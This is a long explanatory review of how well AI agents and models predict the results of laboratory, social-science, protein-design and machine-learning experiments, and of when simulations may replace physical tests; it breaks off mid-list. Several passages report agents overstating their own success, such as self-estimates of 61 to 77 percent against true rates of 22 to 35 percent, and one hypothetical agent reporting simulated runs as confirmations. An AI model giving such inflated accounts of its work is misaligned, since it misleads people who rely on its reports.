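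A typical run scored about 0.4, which means the agent put about 64 percent of pairs of experiments in the right order, compared with 50 percent for a random ranking. Even Opus 5.5 got three pairs in ten wrong. Depending on the agent, the top-ranked candidate had the highest measured value 25 to 45 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for a random pick. Such a ranking helps a laboratory choose what to test first, but a laboratory that skipped the tests and used the top-ranked candidate would usually have missed the best one.

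On the unpublished experiments, the eleven agents with scores on at least nine tasks averaged between 0.206 and 0.405. Twelve of the thirteen configurations did significantly better than random rankings, so the agents weren't merely remembering published results. Scores varied widely between tasks, though. In the two electrolyte tasks described earlier, every agent scored between 0.89 and 0.95 on conductivity but between −0.55 and 0.07 on voltage range.

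GPT-6 Astra did not do detectably better at maximum effort than at medium effort. It typically worked 4.8 times as long on a task and cost about five times as much, but its average score was 0.022 lower. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the data rule out a gain of more than about 0.03. At maximum effort, the agent usually wrote a complete ranking a quarter of the way through its run and spent much of the remaining time revising it. The first ranking was as good as the final one, and when the agent swapped two experiments, the swap was no more likely to improve the ranking than a random swap.

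This comparison used one model at two settings, so it doesn't test whether better models help. Better models do help. Six configurations scored at least 0.393, while the other seven scored 0.315 or less. But the agents evidently spent the extra hours on something other than what they lacked.

### Calculating the wrong quantity

In one of the tasks, an agent has to rank eight boron-containing molecules that fluoresce, meaning that they absorb light and emit some of it again. The agent knows each molecule's structure, the solvent and the concentration, and ranks the molecules by quantum yield, the fraction of absorbed photons that they re-emit.

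A molecule that has absorbed light can release the energy as new light, at some rate *k*ₑ, or lose it in other ways, for instance as heat, at a rate *k*ₗ. The quantum yield is

$$\Phi=\frac{k_e}{k_e+k_l}.$$

Suppose molecule X emits light at a rate of 8 and loses energy in other ways at a rate of 8, while molecule Y emits at 4 and loses energy in other ways at 1 (these numbers are invented). X emits twice as fast, but its quantum yield is 50 percent and Y's is 80 percent. An agent that calculates only emission rates will rank X above Y, and calculating those rates more precisely will make it more confident in the wrong ranking.

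All thirteen agents attempted this task with quantum-chemical calculations, which took between 4.7 and 8 hours. Four ranked the molecules mainly by how strongly they emit and scored between −0.50 and 0.17. Five ranked them by the ways they lose energy and scored between 0.55 and 0.88. The first group probably chose emission strength because chemists' software can estimate it fairly routinely, whereas the losses are much harder to calculate.

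With eight molecules, a random order scores 0.64 or more about one time in twenty, so no single score here is strong evidence. Tu and colleagues looked for explanations after they knew the scores, and across all tasks they found no method that reliably went with better results. Still, the same pattern appeared in a task about the force needed to pull 271 different hydrogels off glass. One agent calculated how strongly the gels' building blocks stick to silica, the main ingredient of glass, and scored −0.38. The measured force depended on the gel's composition, and all ten agents that scored above 0.5 got the direction of the four strongest composition effects right.

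An agent can check its work carefully and still miss this kind of error. In another run, an agent confirmed that its software could reproduce the known position of a molecule bound to its target. It then declared high confidence in its prediction of the weakest binder, but scored −0.6 on a task where four others scored 0.8. It had not checked whether the software's output determined the result of the experiment.

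### Why agreement between agents is weak evidence

Someone without a laboratory might ask several AI systems and trust the answer if they agree. This works well when the systems make independent mistakes. Suppose three agents each have a 70 percent chance of correctly naming the better of two electrolytes. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.343 and all three are wrong with probability 0.027, so a unanimous answer is correct

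$$\frac{0.343}{0.343+0.027}\approx 93\%$$

of the time. If all three follow the same line of reasoning, they always agree, and the unanimous answer is still right only 70 percent of the time.

Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. Tu and colleagues found that the rankings different agents submitted for the same task had an average rank correlation of 0.52 with one another, but only 0.33 with the measurements. On 81 of the 100 published tasks, the agents' rankings were closer to one another than to the measurements.

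The systems share a tendency to predict that results rise or fall steadily as a quantity increases. When experiments differed in a number such as temperature or concentration, about a quarter of the submitted orders followed that number almost perfectly, compared with 11 percent of the measured orders. The team had avoided experiments with a simple trend, so this tendency reduces accuracy more here than it would in an ordinary laboratory.

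Assuming a steady trend can mislead many agents at once. In a task about six copper–gold electrodes, seven agents ranked the electrodes steadily by their proportion of copper to gold, and four submitted exactly the reverse order. The measured order was almost unrelated to that proportion, so both answers scored close to zero. GLM-5.3, one of the weaker agents overall, calculated reaction energies for each alloy, accepted an order with no steady trend, and scored 0.54. A majority vote would have discarded its answer, although with only six electrodes its score could be luck.

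Agreement among the agents is some evidence of accuracy. They generally predicted best on the tasks where they agreed most, and averaging all their rankings gave a score 0.081 higher than the average submission. Averaging removes errors that differ from agent to agent but keeps the ones they share, and shared errors can make agents agree on a wrong ranking. On one cancer task, eleven agents' rankings agreed with each other at 0.90 but averaged only 0.27 against the measurements.

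### SciPredict and the ability to tell which answers to trust

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) compared AI models with human experts on 405 questions from recent physics, chemistry and biology papers. Some questions were multiple choice, some required an answer in words, and some required a number, which had to fall within a range specialists considered acceptable. The models had no web access. The experts, three quarters of whom had doctorates, answered questions in their specialisms.

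The fifteen models got between 14 and 26 percent right, and the experts about 20 percent. These are low scores. Multiple-choice questions make up 40 percent of the set and have three or four options each. If each has one right option, someone who guessed on those and got everything else wrong would score roughly 10 to 13 percent.

The experts were much better than the models at judging which of their own answers to trust. Both groups rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. Experts correctly answered about 5 percent of the questions they rated least predictable and about 80 percent of those they rated most predictable. The models answered about 20 percent correctly at every rating.

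This makes the experts' predictions more useful than their 20 percent accuracy suggests. A laboratory could act on the answers with top ratings, accept being wrong one time in five, and test the rest. This wouldn't save many experiments, because the top-rated questions can't have made up more than about a fifth of the total, or the experts' overall accuracy would have been higher. The models' ratings would have given the laboratory no way to choose which answers to act on.

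The models were more accurate on questions that human experts rated as more predictable, but the models' own predictability ratings did not track their accuracy. A specialist could therefore help by sorting the questions by predictability, even without being better at answering them.

Sehwag and colleagues also gave the models background facts that specialists had chosen for each question, which raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. Most models did better with the full list than with one that left out the facts they already knew, which fits Lombrozo's idea that a mind can hold information without using it. When the models wrote their own background notes, accuracy usually fell. As with the fluorescent molecules, much of the difficulty seems to have been working out which facts matter.

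The best-known models in the test were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, so the range of 14 to 26 percent reflects what AI could do around the beginning of 2026. The gap in self-knowledge may have persisted. In 63 of the reports from Tu and colleagues' newer test, agents stated the rank correlation they expected to achieve. They overestimated it by 0.20 on average, and their expectations were almost unrelated to their actual results. None of these reports came from GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how well the strongest OpenAI model would predict its own performance.

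### How the choice of questions affects the scores

People chose the questions behind each of these percentages, so none of them measures how predictable experiments are in general. Tu and colleagues left out experiments in which the result simply rises or falls with one quantity, since an agent could score highly by extending the trend. This makes the tasks harder than everyday laboratory work. But they also avoided groups with nearly equal results, where the measured order might be due to chance, which makes the tasks easier.

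After pilot runs, 71 of the 100 published tasks were selected partly for "informative difficulty", judged mainly by GPT-6 Astra's scores. Dropping tasks on which Astra scored well would make its final score understate its ability, while dropping those on which it scored very poorly would make the score overstate it. The unpublished tasks offer a rough check because model scores played no part in choosing them. Astra averaged about 0.3 on these, compared with a little over 0.4 on the published tasks. This gives no sign that the selection made Astra's score understate its ability, but Astra has scores on only 12 of the unpublished tasks, and they cover a few narrow subjects.

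For *SciPredict*, specialists removed questions whose answers appeared in the description of the experiment and made sure that the wrong options in multiple-choice questions were plausible. Nearly every model did worse when the researchers asked the same questions without answer options. The same model's score could therefore rise or fall by several percentage points if the mix of question types changed.

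Both tests also rely mostly on published papers, and scientists tend to publish results that are new or surprising. A battery company that makes small changes to a familiar electrolyte probably runs more predictable experiments than the ones in those papers. The company could check by having an agent predict its last hundred measurements before seeing the results. A high score would justify more trust in the agent than any public average would, as long as the next question is of the same kind.

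### Predicting experiments on people

In a typical social-science experiment, researchers randomly choose some people to receive a treatment, such as a cash grant or a text-message reminder, and compare them with people who don't. The difference between the groups is the treatment effect. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), a 2024 study found that GPT-4 could predict the direction and relative strength of treatment effects, even for unpublished experiments, and often more reliably than human experts.

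Some decisions depend on how large an effect is, not just on whether it is larger than others, and the effects predicted in these studies have tended to be too large. A health service might fund a text-message reminder because a model predicts it will raise vaccination rates by 6 percentage points, when the true gain is only 3.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested how well more recent models forecast the size of effects. Economists often register a detailed plan before they run a trial. Vivalt gave models these plans and asked them to forecast the results without web access. She used only papers whose findings first appeared after the models' training data ended. The sample contains 1,459 questions from 36 papers. She tested GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, on the 862 questions from the 21 papers that came out from May 2026 onwards.

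Vivalt measures effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another. On a school test with a standard deviation of 100 points, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations is 5 points. Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Judging that error requires knowing how large the effects were, so Vivalt also compared Astra's average squared error with that of two simple rules. The last column shows the comparison after removing the trials' own random error, for the questions where that was possible.

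| Forecast | Average squared error | With trials' random error removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Always zero | 0.040 | 0.038 |

The last column is the fairer test because even a perfect forecast of the true effect would miss the published figure, which is only an estimate from a limited number of participants. By this measure, Astra's squared error is less than half that of either simple rule. Taking the square root gives a typical error of about 0.12 standard deviations, while the effects themselves were typically about 0.20. A few badly forecast papers account for much of the error. The forecasts are very informative, but they aren't close to replacing a well-run trial when a decision depends on the exact size of the effect.

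The exaggeration looks modest in these data. When Vivalt fitted a straight line to forecasts and results, the slopes for the three newest models were between 0.86 and 0.90, so a forecast that was 0.10 higher went with a result about 0.09 higher. Some of the exaggeration may come from random errors rather than a tendency to exaggerate. Random errors make any forecaster's largest forecasts too large on average, because forecasts with upward errors are more likely to be among the largest.

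Vivalt also asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80 percent of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges did so 75 to 83 percent of the time, and wider ranges tended to come with larger errors. The width of these models' ranges was therefore a useful indication of which results they were likely to get wrong. This contrasts sharply with *SciPredict*, but the reason isn't clear. Most of Vivalt's models are newer, the subject is different, and stating a range may be an easier way to express doubt than rating confidence from 1 to 5.

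The questions are again a selected group. Vivalt began with 14,103 possible questions from 39 papers and dropped most of them because the papers reported no matching result. Vivalt also notes that trials with thorough public plans may be the easiest to forecast. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* mentions work on field experiments in which models had blind spots on subjects such as gender, ethnicity and social norms.

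Some researchers instead have a model play hundreds of survey respondents, then compare the simulated groups. Lifelike answers don't show that the model can predict how a treatment changes people's responses, an objection that *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes in its title. Suppose 60 percent of real people support a policy and a campaign message raises that to 62 percent. A simulation that gives 61 percent for both groups is off by only one point for each group, but it misses the entire effect.

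### Low hit rates in protein design

A prediction that is usually wrong can still be valuable if someone tests it. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 models could design new proteins, a job that usually requires specialised biology models, by reasoning and writing code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory evidence of binding to all five target proteins. Small proteins that bind to a chosen target are useful starting points for drugs because they can block what the target does.

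The company Onava made and tested 322 of these designs, and 35 of them (10.9 percent) bound their targets. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, notes that this is below the 19 percent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. Specialised models also supplied the amino-acid sequences for the GPT-6 designs and chose which ones to test, so 10.9 percent is the success rate of the whole process. The rate without those models is unknown.

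If each design has a probability *p* of binding, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* designs binds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each design has an 11 percent chance of binding (*p* = 0.109), 20 designs have a 90 percent chance of producing at least one binder. The laboratory doesn't need to know in advance which designs will work, because it can test them all and keep the binders. Each failure costs only as much as making and testing one small protein.

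The average combines very different results for different targets. According to the Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 18 of the 35 successful designs bound the protein IL-17A, and only one bound TrkA. If the tests were divided equally, with about 64 designs per target, about 1.6 percent of the TrkA designs succeeded. At that rate, another 64 designs would include at least one binder only about 63 percent of the time, so a smaller experiment could easily have found none.

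These success rates are too low to justify relying on a single untested design, which would fail about nine times in ten. The 35 binders also need more testing before they could be used as drugs, to check whether they bind to anything else, remain stable, have the intended biological effect and are safe.

GPT-6 did far better when it started from proteins that already worked. In a second set of experiments, it redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that attach to their target, and 70 percent of the 182 new versions bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments of antibodies used as medicines, 66 percent still bound. These tasks required preserving binding that other people had already measured, which is much easier than inventing a binder from the shape of the target alone.

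## How well do AI systems predict machine-learning experiments?

A machine-learning experiment should be easier to predict than a protein's binding, because the experiment is itself a computation. The program, data and settings determine the result, apart from some randomness in training, and an agent can read nearly all of them. A lab experiment can also depend on things an agent can't read, such as impurities in a bottle of solvent. But an agent can have everything that determines a result and still not know the result, as in the earlier example of rule 30 and the rows of cells.

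Good predictions would also save a lot of time. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, point out that one run on MLE-bench, a set of past competitions from the website Kaggle, can take up to nine hours, while a language model can make a prediction in seconds. Checking predictions is quick too, at least for small models. An agent whose runs take 15 minutes can check several an hour, while a battery laboratory waits six days to check one.

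### Predicting the effect of 269 ideas

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal and colleagues at the company Autolab AI started from working programs for eight small MLE-bench tasks, such as recognising dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. Three models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3) each proposed and carried out 12 changes per task. The team asked for half of the changes to improve the score and for the other half to look reasonable but make it worse. Of the 288 changes, 269 produced usable results.

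Five models then predicted the score after each change, given the task, the program, its current score, the idea and the exact code edit. To pool tasks with different scoring systems, the team divided every score change by σ, the standard deviation of the actual score changes on that task.

| Model | R² | Right direction | Slope of predicted against actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 |
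| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 |

A model with an R² of 0.49 can still be useful for choosing among many ideas. If predictions and outcomes follow bell curves, the idea a model ranks first in a long list beats the average idea by, on average, √R² times as much as the best idea does. That is 70 percent as much for Opus 5.5 and 36 percent for Kimi K3.

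These averages include both accurate predictions and clear misses. In a task about predicting which online requests for free pizza succeed, Fable 5.1 suggested adding an input for whether the giver's username was known. This presumably reveals the answer, since only a successful request has a giver. Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96σ and the actual gain was 2.75σ, while Kimi K3 predicted a loss. In the dog-breed task, GPT-6 Astra proposed making the starting classifier's penalty on large weights ten times stronger, intending to lower the score. Opus 5.5 predicted a loss of 1.29σ, but the score rose by 1.00σ.

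Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on detecting toxic comments but 0.39 on dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. Each task has only about 34 ideas, so one or two large changes can change R² substantially. Still, the pooled figure could be a badly misleading guide to a new task.

The mix of ideas probably makes the models look better at prediction than they are. Asking for harmful changes as well as helpful ones widens the range of outcomes, which makes them easier to tell apart. An agent trying to improve a program proposes only changes it hopes will help, and their outcomes are likely to be closer together.

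### Do the models underestimate large changes?

Every slope in the table is below 1, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models systematically underestimate how much an idea will change the score. For example, when the actual change was 2σ, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2σ. This describes the data correctly, but it doesn't show that the predictions were too small. The calculation below, which is not from the paper but uses only its figures, suggests they were too large.

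As an invented example, suppose each idea's effect is the sum of two parts, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. A good predictor can see the first part in the code, but the second is pure luck. The outcome is then +2 a quarter of the time, 0 half the time and −2 a quarter of the time, and the best possible prediction is always +1 or −1. These predictions are the right size, because when the predictor predicts +1, the outcome is equally likely to be +2 or 0, which averages +1. But whenever the outcome is +2, the prediction was only +1, so the predictor seems to underestimate large changes by half. The slope of predictions against outcomes and the R² are both 0.5.

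The two are equal for any ideal predictor. Write *p* for the prediction and *y* for the outcome. Var measures how much a quantity varies, and Cov how far two quantities vary together. For a line that gives predictions as a function of outcomes, as in the study,

$$\text{slope}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)},\qquad R^2=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,y)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(p)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)}.$$

If the outcomes average *p* whenever the prediction is *p*, then Cov(*p*, *y*) equals Var(*p*), and both expressions reduce to Var(*p*)/Var(*y*). Such a predictor with an R² of 0.49 would also have a slope of 0.49. Opus 5.5's slope is 0.61, so its predictions are slightly too extreme.

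Dividing R² by the slope gives the slope of the line for outcomes as a function of predictions. For Opus 5.5 this is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.80, so a predicted gain of 1σ typically turned out to be 0.8σ. For the other four models it is between 0.62 and 0.72. With 269 ideas, the 0.80 is uncertain by roughly 0.1 either way, and by somewhat more because ideas that build on one another aren't independent.

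Anyone using these predictions should shrink them. Someone who took the published claim at face value might instead divide each prediction by 0.61, which would turn a predicted gain of 1σ into 1.64σ, about twice what usually happens. The excess is largest for the idea with the highest prediction, which is also the one an agent is most likely to choose, so the chosen idea tends to do worse than predicted (the optimiser's curse).

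### How much of the error is noise?

Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so nobody knows how well a perfect predictor could have done. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated that limit in *TasteVal*, using 1,173 experiments that people and models had designed while working on four of the benchmark's tasks, each with a budget of 40 hours on a powerful graphics processor. The model being tested read an experiment's description, along with earlier experiments from the same attempt and their scores, and predicted the new experiment's score.

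Errors are expressed as a fraction of the score's typical change from one experiment to the next, so an error of 0.5 is half a typical change. Predicting no change gave an average error of 0.608. The researchers then repeated 24 experiments nine times each with different random seeds (the numbers that set the randomness in training). The results varied enough that even someone who knew the true average score would have an average error of at least 0.211.

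Models have now closed half the gap between these figures, which implies an error of about 0.41. The fraction closed depends on the baseline. Predicting the best score so far is just as easy as predicting the last one and has an error of 0.561. Against that baseline, the models have closed about 43 percent of the gap.

Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that models will close 90 percent of the gap to the noise limit by October 2030, with a range from October 2029 to December 2031. The curve they fitted has to end at the noise limit, so they assume models will eventually reach that limit. The range covers uncertainty about the date but not about whether models will reach the limit.

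Knowing how much results vary between identical runs is useful even to someone who runs every experiment. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts measured this variation at the start and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

### Longer reasoning and past results

More reasoning helped the three strongest models in the Autolab study. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. The two weaker models hardly changed. Tu and colleagues, however, found no detectable gain from extra reasoning when models predicted laboratory results. One possible reason is that a model can trace the effects of a change through code it can see, but reasoning can't supply a missing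 fact about a molecule. The three strongest models did worse when the team hid the code, which fits this explanation, though most of the differences were within the margin of error.

Records of earlier experiments improve a model's predictions much more than extra reasoning does. *TasteVal* and the Autolab study both used small problems, but *Language Models as AI Research World Models* draws on 2,653 experiments, many of them on training language models, that took 171,862 hours of GPU time. In one setting, raising Claude Opus 5 from low to maximum effort increased the rank correlation between its predictions and the measured results from 0.61 to 0.65. Giving the model 320 past results at low effort increased the correlation to 0.89. The team tested 13 models in that setting, and the worst score with past results was higher than the best score without them.

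Results from other settings help less and can mislead. One proposed change was a variant of Muon, a method for updating a model's weights. A simple statistical method that looked up similar changes elsewhere predicted an improvement of 0.018, because most of those changes had helped. But the program already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036. Opus 5, without any records, had predicted it would be worse by 0.035.

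All these records come from real runs, so the best predictions in this field depend on someone having already run a few hundred similar experiments.

### Agents that predict first and then run

Zheng and colleagues showed language models two programs for the same task, along with a written summary of the data, and asked which program would score higher. Over 18,438 pairs, the better of two models was right 61.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Given five programs, the model picked the best one 31 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. Zheng and colleagues built an agent, ForeAgent, that relies on these predictions.

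Running the programs wasn't a perfect guide either. Agents normally test a program on data held back from training, but the program that did better on this data also had the better final score only 72.2 percent of the time. Reading the programs for a few seconds therefore improved on guessing by about half as much as running them for hours did.

ForeAgent works in three steps:

1. It writes ten candidate improvements without running any.
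2. It compares them in pairs, using a confidence threshold of 0.7 to filter the judgments.
3. It runs the winner and continues from the measured result.

On five scientific tasks, ForeAgent converged about six times as fast as AIDE, an agent that runs every candidate. It explored 3.2 times as many candidates and did 6 percent better against human competitors. But the test was small, with three attempts at each task, and three of the five tasks also appeared in the data used to study the judge.

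Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, ran a larger test, with 20 tasks and ten attempts at each. They had found language models unreliable at forecasting scores, so they too asked the models only to compare candidates. Their agent wrote 15 candidates at a time and ran the one that won a knockout tournament of these comparisons. On a scale where 1 is the best published result, this raised the average score from 0.684 to 0.711. Running every candidate and keeping the best would have given 0.748, ignoring the resources used by the extra runs, so the model's choices achieved about 42 percent of the possible gain. A second version, which could test candidates in small pilot experiments before choosing, scored 0.729, or about 70 percent of that gain.

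Both versions took roughly 15 hours to reach what the ordinary agent reached in 24. This 1.6-fold speed-up is probably closer to what most users would see than ForeAgent's sixfold speed-up.

### Skipping runs when the prediction is confident

An agent can even skip some runs. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on the logs of 497,056 programs that agents had written and run. The model predicts everything a new program would print, including error messages and the score. More than half of the logged programs had crashed, so much of the model's value is in spotting programs that won't work.

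On 1,700 new programs for the same 17 tasks, the model's predicted output matched the real output 77.9 percent of the time, compared with 41.1 percent for the best general-purpose model tested. The model caught every syntax error, which can be found by reading the code. It did worst on programs that ran out of time, because timing out depends on how fast the program runs.

The model's confidence is the probability it gives to its first prediction, which is whether the program will crash and with what kind of error. If confidence is high, the agent continues as though the predicted output were real; otherwise, it runs the program. Regardless of confidence, the agent always runs a program whose predicted score would be a new best, and it never runs one that the model predicts will run out of time, because such runs waste the most time.

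This gate reduced real running time by 30 to 40 percent across five search methods, with about the same final results. Part of the saving came from using confidence to choose which programs to skip. In a separate test with one of the five methods, the gate used 19 percent less running time than skipping programs at random, for a similar result.

Ko and colleagues trained the model for 43 hours on eight graphics processors, or 344 processor-hours, and the gate saves 2.6 to 3.2 hours per attempt. If an hour saved costs the same as a processor-hour of training, the savings cover the training cost after 110 to 130 attempts. This estimate excludes the half-million runs that produced the training data, so the method suits organisations that already have such logs. It also works best on familiar problems. On three tasks that were not in the training data, only 53.3 percent of the predicted outputs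 matched.

### When an agent's confidence is informative

The *MLE-World* gate works because more confident predictions are more often right, and Zheng and colleagues found the same for their judge. However, *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that agents assessing finished programming work estimated a 61 to 77 percent chance of success, but the true rates were 22 to 35 percent.

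These findings are compatible because a gate can work without full calibration. Confidence has to be higher when the prediction is right than when it is wrong, and someone has to set the threshold by trial on similar tasks, as Ko and colleagues did. The stated confidence can be far too high. It has to be accurate only if someone decides to skip a test because of the number itself, such as "73 percent".

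Language models can become less accurate at predicting experiments as a project progresses without becoming less confident. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) asked language models to compare pairs of proposed changes from the logs of an automated research system. They asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted a verdict only if the two answers agreed. Near the beginning of a project, 82.8 percent of the verdicts were right. After three or more successful changes, only 56.9 percent were right, even though the two answers agreed more often (85 percent of the time, up from 76).

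The late decisions may have been harder, since Ji and Ding compared different stages of real projects and didn't control what each contained. But the record of past attempts held the information the models needed. When Ji and Ding showed them the few past attempts most similar to each proposal, and whether each had worked, accuracy on the late decisions rose to 83.5 percent, a larger improvement than they got from showing the whole history.

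Making an agent write down predictions isn't enough to get this benefit. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built an agent to design programs that find patterns in DNA. The agent stated a hypothesis and a numerical prediction before each test, then compared them with the result. Smith removed these steps one at a time and found that none had improved the score. A simple loop given only the problem and the last attempt scored highest.

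Training can make a model's confidence more reliable. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) used language models to predict how fast small programs would run on a graphics processor, and measured the actual speed when the models were uncertain. Rewarding the models for well-calibrated confidence made their confidence more reliable, but rewarding them only for correct answers wasn't enough.

### Leaving out the last run

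ForeAgent, Foster and colleagues' agent and the *MLE-World* agent all run the candidate they rank highest. The Autolab figures suggest how often a change would help if an agent adopted it without running it first. When Opus 5.5 predicts a gain of 1σ, the actual gain will average 0.8σ, with a standard deviation of about 0.7σ. If the errors follow a bell curve, the change will help about 87 percent of the time.

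An agent that adopted ten such changes without running any would probably have a better program, since their average effect is well above zero. But if the errors are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one of the ten makes the program worse, and the agent couldn't tell which. It would also have no measured score to report. Predicting ten candidates and running one already saves nine runs out of ten, so skipping the last run would save little more.

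This reasoning is weaker when a single run takes weeks, as it can for a large language model. One alternative is to start the run and stop it early if it looks poor. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, showed language models the first fifth of 682 real training runs and asked them to predict the rest. When the quantity being tracked fell smoothly, the best model's error was about 66 percent smaller than the error from assuming no further change. A curve-fitting program given no information about the experiment reduced the error by 62 percent. On the much noisier curves from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, the reductions were 43 percent for the best model and 13 percent for the program.

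Zhao and colleagues also used these forecasts to decide which run in a group to continue. The chosen run came close to the best in the group, and this took at least a third less training than getting the same result by continuing the current leaders. But no method they tried, with or without a language model, could reliably predict which runs would fail.

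## When may a simulation replace a physical test?

The machine-learning agents that predicted results still ran the experiment they ranked highest. Engineers sometimes skip even the final test, with a regulator's approval, and rely on simulations instead. They have fairly detailed rules for deciding when a computed result can replace a physical test.

### Solving the equations and having the right ones

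*Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (Pathmanathan, 2024), a talk for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), distinguishes verification of a simulation from validation. Verification means checking whether the program solves its equations correctly and how large the numerical error is, while validation means checking whether the result matches the real world.

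A pendulum shows the difference. If θ is its angle from the vertical, *L* its length and *g* the strength of gravity, then

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2}=-\frac{g}{L}\sin\theta.$$

Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, describe a simple program for calculating a pendulum's motion. At each short time step, the program treats the acceleration as constant and calculates the new angle and speed. After one small swing back and forth, the pendulum should return to its starting angle. With 250 steps per swing, the calculated angle is about 4 percent too large, and with 500 steps it is about 2 percent too large. You can detect this error without a physical pendulum by halving the time step and seeing how much the answer changes. For this method, the change is roughly half the original error.

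A real pendulum slows down and stops because of friction and air resistance, which the equation leaves out. Smaller time steps only bring the program closer to the equation's pendulum, which swings forever. To find out how much the air matters, someone has to compare the program with a real pendulum or use earlier measurements of air resistance.

Validation errors can be far larger than 4 percent. Pumps that support a failing heart can tear red blood cells, so designers simulate the blood flow and estimate the damage. Dirkes (2026) compared several such estimates with measurements from two standard test devices, a pump and a nozzle. Widely used equations, which estimate damage from the stress on the cells, gave results that differed from the measurements by several orders of magnitude. A model of how the cells stretch and leak through pores in their membranes gave results within the spread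 of the measurements. Verification would not have fixed the first set of equations. Accurate results on the two test devices also don't establish that a model will be accurate for a new pump. The FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* states that its blood-damage data cover only those two shapes and that a manufacturer may need to validate its own device separately.

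### Experiment or argument?

Beisbart and Norton extend Norton's argument view from thought experiments to simulations. They say the relevant ways to learn about the world are observing it and inferring from what we already know. A simulation makes no new contact with the thing it simulates, so it must work by inference. They think this is easier to see for simulations than for thought experiments, because a patient enough person could check a simulation step by step without any special insight.

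Monte Carlo simulations, which use random numbers, do not seem to be an exception. To estimate the sum of all whole numbers up to a million, a program can draw 10,000 of them at random, add them and multiply by 100. The answer will probably be within 1.15 percent of the truth. The program seems to be observing something because the draws are unpredictable and may come from a physical device such as a Geiger counter. Beisbart and Norton reply that a roulette wheel, or a formula that generates random-looking numbers, would give nearly the same answer. An experiment on a Geiger counter would be meant to reveal its peculiarities, while a good Monte Carlo simulation is designed so that they don't matter.

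Wendy Parker (2009), in *Does matter really matter?*, disagrees that simulations and experiments are different in kind. She suggests that simulation studies are material experiments "in a straightforward sense", because a computer is a physical object that the researcher puts into a chosen state and observes. She also asks how much it matters whether an experiment uses the same material as its target. Sometimes it matters very little. For example, a forecaster learns much more about tomorrow's weather from a computer than from a tank of air and water, even though the tank contains the same ingredients as the weather.

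*Why computer simulations are not inferences* takes a middle position. It accepts that simulations follow the logic of valid arguments, but holds that people don't use or learn from them as they do arguments. It describes simulations as "surrogate experiments" that researchers knowingly carry out on the wrong kind of system.

Eric Winsberg, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a simulation study more broadly, to include choosing a model, running it, studying the output and justifying the conclusions about the real system. Under this definition, checking the step size and comparing the output with data are part of the method, much as calibrating an instrument is part of a laboratory experiment.

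This dispute matters less than one might expect, because both views require observations of real pendulums. If the pendulum program is an experiment on a computer, we need those observations to justify thinking that the computer behaves like a pendulum, and if it is an argument, we need them to justify its premises. The argument view is still useful because it helps us avoid counting simulated runs as new data. A thousand runs of a program that ignores air resistance provide no better evidence about air resistance than one run. An agent that reports "confirmed in 1,000 simulated trials" may have reduced its numerical error, but it has not made 1,000 observations of the world.

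### A bone plate under V&V 40

Engineers can ask how much evidence a particular decision needs without settling the philosophical question. In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a procedure for doing this with simulations of medical devices. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* (Park and Lee, 2026) applies it to a titanium plate that surgeons screw onto a broken rib. Manufacturers normally test such plates by laying them across two rollers, pressing down with two more, and recording how the force rises as the plate bends.

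Park and Lee's main case went as follows:

1. **Question of interest.** Does adding screw holes, and therefore length, make the plate perform worse in the bending test?
2. **Context of use.** The team validates the simulation on an eight-hole plate, then uses it to answer the question for plates with ten and twelve holes, without testing them.
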